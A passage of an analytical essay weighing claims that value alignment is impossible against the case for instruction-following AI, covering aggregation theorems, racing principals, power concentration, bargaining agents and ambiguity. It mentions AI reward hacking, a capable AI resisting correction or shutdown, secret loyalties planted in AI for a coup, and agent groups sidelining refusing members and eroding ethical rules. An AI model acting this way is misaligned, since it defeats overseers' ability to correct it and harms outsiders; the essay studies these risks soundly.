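Nayebi concludes from this and related bounds that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. The numbers in the table don't look intractable, since 100 million bits is about 12 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The number of bits becomes enormous only if the number of objectives does, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every possible situation. If it takes 50 yes-or-no facts to describe a situation, there are 2⁵⁰ situations, and even two agents would need about 45 quadrillion bits. The theorem doesn't show that human values are this numerous. If they come down to a few hundred considerations, agreeing on them could take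 fairly few bits.

The analysis also differs from an impossibility theorem like Arrow's. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the number of messages that rational agents need to reach agreement, so in the model they can always agree if they talk long enough. The agents all estimate scores on the same objectives. Two real people could agree exactly on how helpful and how private a system is and still disagree about which matters more. The model leaves out this kind of disagreement, which is what makes merging hard.

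Because alignment gets harder as the number of objectives grows, Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values. He also suggests delegating some objectives or disclosing them progressively. Progressive disclosure resembles instruction-following, where a principal states an objective when it becomes relevant. Nayebi's candidate for a small set is a group of values meant to keep an AI corrigible. People who disagree about ethics may still agree that they want to be able to switch off a malfunctioning AI. But values that are easy to agree on may not be enough to make an AI safe, and Nayebi lists which small sets would be enough as an open question.

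Some of Nayebi's results are harder for the critics to set aside, because they apply even to one person with one AI and one objective. In the model, agents have limited computing power, as real ones do, and learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about a very rare situation, by one part in a million, they may need something like a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that in a large enough range of situations, some reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable, and recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. If this is right, an instruction-following AI will also misread its principal somewhere, and the critics' argument depends on whether the principal can correct the error.

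### Whether intent presupposes values

A more direct objection is that an AI can't do what someone means without knowing what they value. A commenter on Herd's 2025 essay argued that people want an AI that does what they mean, not just what they say, so the real target is whatever their values imply they mean. An AI that understood those values perfectly and acted on them would be functionally the same as one that had them.

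The October 2025 essay *Intent alignment seems incoherent* develops this objection. When an instruction is ambiguous, the AI must use its own judgment or ask. The answer will contain new ambiguities, so the AI also needs judgment about when to stop asking. It has to know how its developers would trade off conflicting goals, such as making code fast and making it easy to maintain. It should also refuse a request if the results would be horrible by the developers' own standards. In one of the essay's examples, a disgruntled programmer takes over the channel through which the AI receives instructions. If the AI obeys, it isn't serving its developers' intent, but if it ignores the programmer, it needs another way to tell what the developers want. The essay concludes that intent alignment either turns into something like coherent extrapolated volition for the developers or breaks down at some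 point.

Herd agreed about long-term intent, since people have few long-term intentions for an AI to follow. By intent alignment he means serving a person's short-term intent, which is roughly following instructions as the person meant them. The essay's author answered that the hijacked channel is a problem in the short term too. This is true, but an AI may not need a full account of its developers' values to solve that problem. A bank clerk can spot a forged signature without knowing what the customer wants out of life. A skilled impersonator would be harder to detect, and Herd lists this among the open problems.

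The objection is right that an AI needs some knowledge of its principal's values to interpret requests. How much depends on the request. "Stop the car" requires very little, while "cure cancer" raises questions about which experiments are acceptable and who should bear the risks. But knowing someone's values doesn't commit an AI to acting on all of them. In an example from the discussion of Herd's essay, a person asks for coffee, and an AI with a lot of initiative reshapes the person's life so that they sleep better and no longer want it. Another AI might use the same knowledge only to make the coffee with the milk the person likes.

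The list of requirements in *Intent alignment seems incoherent* also allows for a less ambitious AI. In extreme cases, it requires the AI either to anticipate how its developers would settle a trade-off or to recognize that the case is extreme and ask them. Noticing that a decision is unusual can often be easier than knowing the right answer, as when a junior doctor calls a specialist. An AI that failed to notice that a case was extreme would still make the mistake the essay describes.

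Herd's main reply is that instruction-following tolerates more error. He concedes that following instructions perfectly would require a perfect understanding of the principal's values. But if the AI's understanding is imperfect, the principal can still spell out a request in more detail, and the AI can check before doing something the principal might hate. An AI that acts independently on slightly wrong values has no such source of correction, so it would keep pursuing those values and could make the error permanent.

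In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar case. He accepts for the sake of argument that if a superintelligence optimized the world extremely hard for slightly flawed values, the result would be worthless to people. This is a serious problem for a "sovereign AI", one that people trust to shape the future without further correction. An AI that safely follows instructions needs to reliably refuse to go rogue in the dangerous situations it actually meets, but it doesn't need its own correct plan for the future. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can make mistakes that no human would make and still be reliable enough to use.

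### Slow progress and reversible mistakes

How much error is tolerable depends on what happens after a mistake. Herd says that even one failure to follow instructions in a thousand seems far too many for safety, although extra internal checks might make a system more tolerant of such failures. Suppose an AI receives 10,000 requests a day and misreads one in a thousand, and its principals catch nine out of ten of the misreadings in time. They will then miss one each day. A wrongly booked flight costs some money, but if the AI publishes a dangerous secret or disables its own off switch, a correction the next day will come too late.

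The argument would be much stronger if principals required the AI to check with them before doing anything irreversible. The AI would have to recognize which actions are irreversible, but it would not need to know whether they are good. But some changes are hard to recognize because they happen gradually. An AI that slowly influences what its principal wants, as in Großmann's "performative target shift", may never see a need to ask.

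The argument also depends on how fast AI improves. Herd's plan assumes that months or years will pass between AI with roughly human abilities and AI far beyond them, so that people can question each system and fix the problems they find before building a much more capable one. He accepts that the approach would be far less attractive if the jump were sudden. Engineers can repair a moderately capable AI that has misunderstood an order to accept shutdown, but a much more capable AI with the same misunderstanding might be able to stop them.

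Carlsmith is also mainly concerned with intermediate levels of capability. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse opportunities for power when their motivations are strange, and thinks developers who have to do so should move quickly to a different approach. He acknowledges that an AI's motivations have to carry over safely to new situations the first time a failure would be catastrophic. This applies above all to its willingness to accept correction.

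### Intent alignment as a stepping stone

Herd's November 2024 post, *Intent alignment as a stepping-stone to value alignment*, proposed that developers first build an AI that follows instructions, then have it help them work out how to build one with good values. The first AI would only have to follow instructions well enough to help with the second. By 2025, Herd considered this the most likely path to survival and flourishing, although he also called it a gamble. Christiano similarly suggested that people with AI assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, even if the assistants only ever helped with short-term goals.

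A commenter on Herd's 2025 essay asked whether people could simply instruct such a superintelligence to act autonomously to do the right thing. Herd replied that the question is how the AI would understand "the right thing", but that intent alignment could grow into value alignment combined with corrigibility if people got it right enough. The commenter's instruction is much the same as Gabriel's "do what is best for everyone", so the stepping-stone plan only delays the point at which the impossibility claims apply to ambitious value alignment.

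Postponing them could still help with the unproved claims. The anti-codifiability thesis is a conjecture, and a capable assistant might find a better way to describe people's values or show that a rough description is good enough. But no amount of intelligence will overturn a theorem, so even a superintelligence couldn't find a rule that meets all four of Arrow's conditions for three or more options. It could explain what would follow from giving up each condition, but someone would still have to choose which one to give up.

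Even then, people may also decide not to specify their values. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano suggests counting an outcome as valuable to the extent that a person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. This replaces a list of values with a procedure, but for a whole society someone would still have to decide who deliberates and how to settle disagreements. Carlsmith doesn't think handing the world to a perfectly benevolent AI is clearly ideal, and would rather have safe AI help people decide what kinds of AI to build next. If people kept using correctable AI and never built a sovereign one, they would never need the complete specification that the impossibility claims rule out. They would have to keep making the decisions themselves, and those authorized to instruct the AI would have the most influence over whose values it served.

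## The case that conflicting principals and power bring the problem back

Defenders of the impossibility claims argue that even if every AI understood its principal and did what that principal wanted, the question of whose values count would return as a conflict between principals. A company's AI would help it against its competitors, and a government's AI would help it against its rivals. People without a capable AI would depend on how much the people who had one cared about them.

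In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort these situations by how many people delegate work and how many AI systems do it. The table gives an example of each type.

| | One AI | Many AIs |
|---|---|---|
| One human | A manager with an assistant | A manager with a team of AI agents |
| Many humans | A committee that shares one system | Rival companies with their own systems |

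Most alignment research has been about one human with one AI. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one human if it acts enough like a single person for an AI to treat it as one, though they leave open how anyone would tell.

Critch and Krueger argue that an arrangement with one person and one AI would not last, which they call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any powerful AI, and its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never been confident of succeeding. The creators could make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to build their own. Success with one person and one AI would therefore soon lead to many people with many AIs, and the designers would not have allowed for how these systems affect each other. As a precedent, Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which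 they attribute to trading algorithms run by competing firms.

The aggregation theorems apply directly when many people share one AI. Giving each person a separate AI seems to avoid the theorems, so defenders of the impossibility claims need to show that something still goes wrong.

### A race that neither principal wants

Two companies are each deciding whether to race ahead with a risky system or hold back and test it. Each has an AI that serves it perfectly. The table shows both companies' payoffs for each outcome, with company A's first.

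| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So whatever A's AI expects B to do, it recommends racing, and B's AI recommends the same to B. Both companies end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Neither AI has misread its instructions, and a better understanding of either company's values wouldn't have helped. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about AI assistants that act competently and rationally for their users.

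This is a real problem for the critics, but it differs from the one in Arrow's theorem. Both companies rank mutual restraint above a mutual race, so any rule that respects unanimity will too. But the companies have no way to enforce restraint. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who races pays the other company 2. A lone racer would then end up with 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. A company that held back while the other raced would also get 2, more than the 1 it would get by joining in. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the other company does, provided someone can collect the fine. Courts can do this for companies in one country, but rival governments may have no one to enforce their agreements.

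Companies that expect to meet again can also agree to hold back until one of them races, and then race in every later round. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of a further round is always at least one in three. But a race to build very powerful AI may have only one round, because the winner could gain such a lead that the loser's threats would no longer matter.

Critch and Krueger list racing among the possible side effects of solving alignment for one person and one AI. A company that trusts its AI to obey may be more willing to deploy it. Critch and Krueger suggest that rival developers could give each other some control over how each uses its technology, or agree in advance on who would probably win and combine their efforts accordingly. A merger would end the race, but it would bring back the aggregation problem, because the merged project would have two principals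 who must agree on what their AI should do.

People can also do badly without competing. Suppose ten people each have 100 units of resources. A unit spent on a private ideal is worth 1 to the spender and nothing to the others, while a unit spent on something they all care about is worth 0.5 to each of the ten. A faithful AI would advise its principal to fund the private ideal, and everyone would get 100. If all ten funded the shared good instead, each would get 500. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls such goods "moral public goods" and proposes that people agree to fund them together, as a form of moral trade.

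*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes tests of five commercial AI models in a similar game, which researchers first devised to study climate change. Six players have 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, there is a known probability that a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units. If everyone contributes 2 per round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 unless the catastrophe happens. The group therefore does better on average by contributing when the risk is above one half. But a player who expects nothing from the others should also give nothing, because one player's 40 units can't reach the target.

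When there was no risk, contributing could only cost a player money, yet some models contributed. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered removed most of these contributions. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little at low risk to giving its fair share at high risk. The generosity of current models might prevent some races, but these results suggest that it doesn't reliably follow the interests of the person they are playing for. Training them to serve that person more faithfully might remove this generosity.

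People who delegate such games to machines can do well as a group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which constrained autonomous agents helped people cooperate. However, some participants gained much more than others, which may be why most said afterwards that they would prefer to play for themselves.

### People who are nobody's principal

In the race, everyone whose payoff appeared in the table had an AI, but many people whom AI affects won't have one. A bank's AI may serve the bank perfectly, but it will consider loan applicants' interests only as far as the bank does, or as far as the law and the AI's developers require.

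Some defenders conclude that developers shouldn't aim for intent alignment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The definition of intent alignment mentions only a principal and an AI, so an AI can meet it while harming everyone else.
2. Supporters hope that intent-aligned AI will help people build AI that serves society as a whole. This will happen only if the people who control the early systems want it to.
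3. Those people will disagree with each other, and they will have a reason to resist, because they would be giving up power. Their advantage over everyone else will also grow while they wait.
4. Solving intent alignment first could therefore make the larger problem harder, and might even leave the world in more danger than before.

The proposed alternative is to build AI around values that a society has settled on through democratic deliberation carried out entirely by people. Such an AI could then help restrain AIs that serve only their owners.

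The point about incentives is a serious objection to treating intent alignment as a stepping stone, but the alternative has difficulties too. A democracy needs a procedure for settling disagreements, and choosing one is an aggregation problem. One country's voters also can't speak for people abroad. And developers have to sell their products, but few customers would pay for an assistant that worked on whatever was best for humanity. A law that set limits on every AI might be more practical than asking companies to build AI with no loyalty to its users.

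Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) make a more moderate criticism in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They say discussion of alignment has centered on "one-to-one" cases, in which one AI is aligned with one person, partly because even these are technically hard. But a person's instructions, intentions and preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. They argue for social value alignment, in which AI embodies principles that the people it affects widely endorse. They accept that aligning AI with intentions may be an important step toward this goal.

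Gabriel and Ghazavi also doubt that adding up preferences would be enough. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people about moral trade-offs for self-driving cars. In poorer countries, people tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. Many people can share a view that is hard to justify, so even a perfect method of merging opinions could produce an unjust rule. Gabriel and Ghazavi look for shared principles instead.

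Published guidelines for AI tend to agree on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Gabriel and Ghazavi report a well-founded concern that the people who write such guidelines don't represent everyone the technology affects. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later proposed aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. This is true, though people who disagree about values may find it easier to agree on a procedure.

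Developers already train commercial AI to follow some rules that protect outsiders. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still follow these rules when several work together. They set 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, in a scenario based on a real case in which a US regulator had alleged wrongdoing. In one, the consultancy had to propose how a regional bank could grow. In the real case, Countrywide Financial had grown through discriminatory lending and paid a $335 million settlement. In the other two tasks, an AI team wrote software, such as a program that chose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

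Groups of agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. In a task about selling painkillers, for instance, single agents scored 5.16 and groups scored 3.42. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also found a gap.

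Shen and colleagues trace the problem to how the groups divided the work. Agents with a narrow task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole project, and agents that behaved well didn't correct the others. When some agents refused to take part, the rest stopped emailing them and carried on. Adding a review step alone did not eliminate the problem.

This experiment didn't test rival principals, because all the agents in each group worked toward the same goal. Shen and colleagues also designed the tasks to bring out a conflict, and they don't claim that every model behaves this way. But the result is relevant to people other than the client, because the groups served the client's business goals better while weakening the rules that were supposed to protect them.

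Großmann describes several other experiments from 2026. In one, pressure to conform pushed a population of agents toward the opposite of their default opinions. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted changed the group's decision, although the models and prompts stayed the same. Großmann notes that none of these experiments, including the one by Shen and colleagues, established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. They are therefore evidence about groups of imperfect agents, and the case that perfect service to each principal isn't enough still depends on arguments like the race.

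### How faithful AI could concentrate power

Herd defends instruction-following but concedes that it makes conflict among people a worse problem, because people stay in charge and may fight over who gives the orders. If companies and governments believe that someone can control a superintelligence, they have a reason to race for one. Herd says he wouldn't want to be a principal, because it would make him a target. He also worries that vicious people seem overrepresented among history's leaders. He thinks the most likely outcome is that developers solve the technical problem and society then fails to handle the result.

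A sudden seizure of power is the clearest danger. A coup has usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that appeared to serve the public, and it might go unnoticed until the AI was running much of the government or army. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan the takeover or develop weapons. Intent alignment would help a leader who wanted an obedient army, because an AI that followed only the leader's orders would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes do.

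Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. They would have to define which orders are illegal, and the hardest cases might come in a crisis when officials disagree about who is lawfully in charge, but they would not need a complete theory of human values. Most people would presumably support the rule. A bigger difficulty is that a leader who controlled the training could leave it out.

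People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people influence them deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work, so they tend to collapse if they fail to support basic human needs. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output.

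If AI did people's work more cheaply, most households would lose their wages and need the state to redistribute the profits. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to represent them. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profited from automation could use their growing wealth to influence it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process. A company that kept strict human oversight would make decisions more slowly than its rivals and might go out of business.

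They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their share of economic influence, from one in which people can no longer afford basics such as land and energy. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent either. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

This argument is strongest for people with little capital. If every AI served a human principal, the owners of the most productive AI would still be powerful, so the result would be inequality rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI work may become too fast and complex for people to oversee. An owner who tells an AI to maximize profit and stops checking what it does has only nominal control. The AI might accept correction at any moment, but the owner might not know what to correct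 or might be unable to accept the delay. Critch and Krueger similarly argue that if society comes to depend on AI for something like distributing food, switching it off may be politically impossible even when it is malfunctioning.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A political backlash could interrupt that progress, and voters who are losing their jobs have a strong motive to support one. Kulveit and colleagues would expect companies to resist, but their success is uncertain. The scenario relies on plausible incentives, but several of them would have to overcome opposition at the same time.

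Some institutions could weaken well before people lose their jobs. Großmann observes that public bodies often rely on the time and money it takes to submit hundreds of comments or applications. AI greatly reduces both, so people with lawful aims could overwhelm a system built to handle submissions from humans, even if each person's AI did what that person asked.

### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy proposes preventing conflict between principals by giving each person a simulated universe so realistic that nobody could tell it from the physical world. A superintelligent AI would run each universe and keep adjusting it to its occupant's values. The occupant could be a king or face challenges like those in a well-designed video game, and the other inhabitants could be characters without consciousness. People could visit each other's universes. Two people could share one if they accepted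 a common set of values, and they could "divorce" if it didn't work out.

This is an extreme form of intent alignment, with one AI and one world for each principal. It removes the need to merge values within each universe, but Yampolskiy assumes that the other two steps, extracting and encoding each person's values, are already solved. He also assumes that the AI is well aligned and won't tamper with the occupant's mind to raise the satisfaction score.

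Yampolskiy says the arrangement would be better for everyone except people who want others' values to be less fully met. But many ordinary wishes are about other people or the physical world. A mother may want to live with her real son, who would prefer a universe of his own. Someone else may want to protect the actual Amazon rainforest, not a perfect copy. Such people could be deceived about where they were, but their wishes would still be unfulfilled.

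The universes would also have to run on physical computers. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might attack these machines, and that a superintelligence acting as the "operating system" of the physical world would have to allocate resources. He leaves the machines' security to future work and doesn't offer a rule for allocating resources. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulations, but a large supply doesn't determine how much each person should get.

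Majority voting can't reliably settle the matter. Suppose three people are dividing a fixed amount of computing power and each wants as much as possible:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Z | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, persons 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and persons 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. Each option therefore loses to another by majority vote, as in Condorcet's paradox. Adding equal shares as a fourth option wouldn't end the disagreement, because persons 1 and 2 would each get more under X.

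The three could agree in advance to divide everything equally and never vote on it again. This might be a good rule, but it would still be a collective decision, and somebody would have to enforce it. People would also first have to decide whether ten copies of someone are entitled to ten shares, because Yampolskiy suggests that copies of a person from different stages of life could each have a simulation.

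### Bargaining between personal AIs

People who still share the physical world could let their AIs negotiate. Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, describes a future in which everyone has a personal AI advocate that knows their preferences and makes deals with other people's advocates. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult because people have to find everyone involved, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Krier thinks AI could make it much cheaper and easier.

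For example, suppose a delivery company would save $5 by sending a truck down a street where the fumes would do $3 of harm. If residents have a right to clean air, the company's AI can offer their AIs $4, and both sides gain. If the company has a right to use the street, it saves $5 and pays nothing. The truck takes the same route either way, and nobody has to produce a complete ranking of clean air against fast deliveries, but the residents are $4 better off if the right is theirs.

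This reply works well for everyday conflicts. It could also prevent some races, since two AIs could have negotiated a contract with the fine from the earlier example. And it could help people who are weak on their own. Krier imagines the AIs of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for accepting a factory's pollution. But Krier accepts several limits.

People have to choose collectively which rights bargaining starts from, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. The initial distribution of wealth also affects the deals people make. For example, a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because they need cash now. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which also favors bargaining between coalitions of people and AI, notes that Coase's theorem by itself doesn't address fairness. Krier would start from the rights that courts have already established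 and change them through democratic politics.

Some people will have better AI than others. Krier suggests that governments could give poorer citizens vouchers for a basic advocate, much as they provide public defenders. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute objects that contracts for everything might still favor the rich, and that AI agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do. Vouchers wouldn't make a basic model as capable as the best one. If that difference affects the terms of most deals, the gap in wealth could grow with each round of bargaining.

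Bargaining also can't deal with someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen, since there is no price at which other people should accept it. Krier leaves such threats, and the enforcement of contracts, to the state. The law would set the outer limits on each AI, the company that supplied it would add its own terms, and the AI would serve its user within both. So even Krier, a strong supporter of personal AI, doesn't want it to serve its principal without limits.

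Relying on the state raises the problem of power again. Krier discusses a difficulty that the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. People who hold political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody above them can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that public records of deals and automated audits would bring greater consequences for abuse. These measures might deter an official who takes bribes, but they would be much less useful against a leader who no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

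### Politics and aggregation

Critics can reply that these are all political problems. People had rival interests, arms races and tyrants long before AI, and they developed laws, treaties and elections to deal with them. None of these works perfectly, but no theorem shows that they can't work well enough. Critch and Krueger give the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful example. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed an agreement to ban them.

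The defenders are right that these problems remain after intent alignment succeeds, but most of them aren't aggregation problems. The table shows which ones an agreed method of merging preferences would solve.

| Problem | Would merging preferences solve it? | What else would people need? |
|---|---|---|
| Race between principals | No, both already prefer mutual restraint | Agreements that someone can enforce |
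| AI-enabled coup | No, most people would already oppose it | Checks on whoever commands the AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, few people would choose it | Lasting influence that doesn't depend on their work |
| Harm to people who are nobody's principal | Partly, by giving their interests some weight | Limits that bind the principals |
| Starting rights for bargaining | Mostly | Courts |
| Shares of computing power between universes | Mostly | Secure machines |

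When aggregation is needed, people usually need to settle one question at a time, such as who may use a street or how to divide a supply of energy, and they can do this without agreeing on everything they value. Critch and Krueger observe that company directors with conflicting aims can accept a common plan, and that standard bylaws help them agree in advance on how to handle later disputes. They also expect people to agree more easily on avoiding human extinction than on what would benefit humanity. Neither kind of agreement is a complete specification of human values, which ambitious value alignment would require.

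The defenders argue more convincingly that agreement on limits may come too late. Governments took 14 years to agree on a treaty after a discovery about the ozone layer, and AI could change much faster. A society can usually correct a bad rule as long as the people who suffer under it can still vote, strike or refuse to cooperate. If AI takes away that leverage before people have agreed on limits, those who control the AI will have little reason to negotiate.

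## Whether ambiguous language defeats an AI that can ask what was meant

An AI that serves one person has no conflicting preferences to merge, but it still has to work out what that person means. Howe and Yampolskiy argue that it won't always succeed, because wholly unambiguous communication is impossible in a natural language such as English.

They give examples from several levels of language. At the level of sound, a voice-controlled car might mistake "Drive me up to Oxridge" for "Drive me off a bridge". At the level of grammar, "Eliminate the target with a bomb" may be an order to bomb someone or to kill someone who is carrying a bomb. Hearing every word correctly and knowing what each one means wouldn't settle which is meant, because the sentence fits two grammatical structures.

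Context often resolves ambiguity. If the only weapon available is a rifle, an order to attack a person with a bomb must mean a person carrying a bomb. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) therefore counts a request as underspecified only if the words and the available context together don't determine what the user wants done. Howe and Yampolskiy agree that context resolves many ambiguities, but sometimes there isn't enough of it. Someone who hears "the tail of the dog was long" can't tell whether the speaker meant "tail" or "tale".

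### Ambiguity in an endless conversation

Howe and Yampolskiy support their claim with a Markov chain, a probability model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. The conversation is in state 0 when ambiguous and state 1 when clear, and each utterance is one step. The table gives the transition matrix.

| | Next: ambiguous (0) | Next: clear (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Now: ambiguous (0) | α | 1 − α |
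| Now: clear (1) | 1 − β | β |

Here α is the probability that ambiguity persists and β is the probability that clarity persists. All four entries are greater than zero, because speakers can introduce an ambiguity, ignore it or clear it up.

If β is the probability that a clear utterance is followed by another clear one, then a conversation that starts out clear stays clear for the next *n* utterances with probability βⁿ. Because β is less than 1, this probability shrinks toward zero as the conversation continues. With β = 0.9, it is about 35% after 10 utterances, 0.5% after 50 and 0.003% after 100. In an endless conversation, ambiguity appears with probability 1. Howe and Yampolskiy accept that a finite conversation can be perfectly clear, but they get their result by treating all human language as one infinite sequence of utterances.

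The same reasoning shows that clarification is as inevitable as ambiguity in this model. The probability that a conversation is still ambiguous after *n* more utterances is αⁿ, which also shrinks toward zero, so the chain leaves the ambiguous state with probability 1.

A more useful question is how much of the conversation is ambiguous. In the long run, the ambiguous share is (1 − β) / ((1 − α) + (1 − β)), and the average run of ambiguous utterances has length 1 / (1 − α). The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

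| | α | β | Ambiguous share | Average spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI rarely asks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 12.5% | 1.43 utterances |
| The AI asks about most ambiguities | 0.05 | 0.9 | 9.5% | 1.05 utterances |
| The AI asks and the principal speaks more clearly | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.0% | 1.05 utterances |

Asking questions shortens spells of ambiguity but doesn't stop the principal from starting new ones. Even if every ambiguity ended at the next utterance, 9.1% of utterances would still be ambiguous with β = 0.9. The AI wouldn't necessarily get those requests wrong, because it could wait for an answer before acting.

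The chain counts ambiguities but ignores how much harm a misreading would do, so "Which shade of blue?" counts the same as "Which patient?" Its probabilities are also fixed, so it can't represent an AI that learns its principal's habits and needs to ask less often. Like the "Disobey!" paradox, the result rules out an AI that handles every possible case correctly, and no human assistant does that either.

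Howe and Yampolskiy suggest that a system could hand ambiguous cases to a human, provided it can detect the ambiguity or measure its own uncertainty. They don't conclude that ambiguity makes AI unusable. Their suggestion is close to what the critics propose, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether an AI can detect ambiguity or measure its uncertainty.

### How much a question has to settle

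The answer to a clarifying question can be ambiguous too, which seems to lead to an endless series of questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes what a user wants as a finite list of the choices the user cares about. Any reasonable assumption will do for everything else, so the questions can stop even if the request has infinitely many readings. For instance, someone who asks about "senior" employees may care whether that means age or rank, but not how the AI formats the answer. This assumes that the user has settled preferences about the task, which is more plausible for a staff report than for the far future.

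In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) share Christiano's view that an AI should weigh the expected value of an answer against the burden of interrupting someone. Suppose an AI is 90% sure which of two files its principal wants to delete, and asking would take one minute of the principal's time. If restoring a wrongly deleted file takes five minutes, guessing loses half a minute on average, so the AI should guess. If there is no backup and rewriting the file takes 500 minutes, guessing loses 50 minutes on average, so the AI should ask. A good assistant therefore asks more often as mistakes become harder to undo. Herd's reply that instruction-following tolerates error works only if the AI's wrong guesses are mostly easy to undo.

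### The argument that harm can't be completely specified

Young (2025) claims in *What is Harm?* that nobody can completely specify what counts as harm, which is a broader claim than Howe and Yampolskiy's. If that is true, no number of questions would give an AI a full account of what its principal wants to avoid.

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a situation is truly harmful. The mutual information I(O;I) is the part of that uncertainty that the AI's specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) is always less than H(O) if the true standard of harm is external to the system. The proof sketch is by contradiction. Because the true standard is external, it contains information that the specification lacks, but a perfect specification would fully determine the true standard.

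The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. A standard can come from outside a system and still have a complete copy inside it. Suppose a chemist labels two substances as safe and two as poisonous, and a robot stores the list. For a substance picked at random, the uncertainty about its label, H(O), is 1 bit. The list removes all of that uncertainty, so the two quantities are equal, even though the chemist chose the labels. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain everything about its territory. But a map can correctly show which country every town is in, and a specification of harm only has to classify each situation as harmful or not.

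The conclusion may still be right about harm, for a different reason. Young imagines an AI that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. People disagree about which choice does less harm, and perfect medical predictions wouldn't settle it. Young calls this spread of possible meanings "semantic entropy." Young's claims about it are conjectures, including that no finite learning process could produce a complete model of such a concept.

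Young also proposes I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety. In a hypothetical example, H(O) is 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4 of them, so the ratio is 0.5. Young would estimate H(O) from how much people disagree about what is harmful, but the chemist's list has an entropy of 1 bit without any disagreement. The ratio also weights a bruise the same as a death, so a system with a higher ratio isn't necessarily safer.

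Even if the theorem were sound, it would rule out only a complete specification, and an AI that can ask doesn't need one. In the hospital, it could ask the doctor in charge whom to treat first. The answer would settle that case without defining harm in every other case. Young's recommendations are similar to the critics'. They include refining specifications through interaction between people and AI, keeping meaningful human oversight, and building systems that operate safely with incomplete specifications.

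But an AI that asks questions can learn only what the principal knows. Young notes that some harms emerge long after the decision, as when people discover years later that an algorithm was biased. If an AI had asked beforehand whether the algorithm was harmful, the principal would have sincerely given the wrong answer. People would then have to rely on correcting the system afterwards.

### Noticing that something is missing

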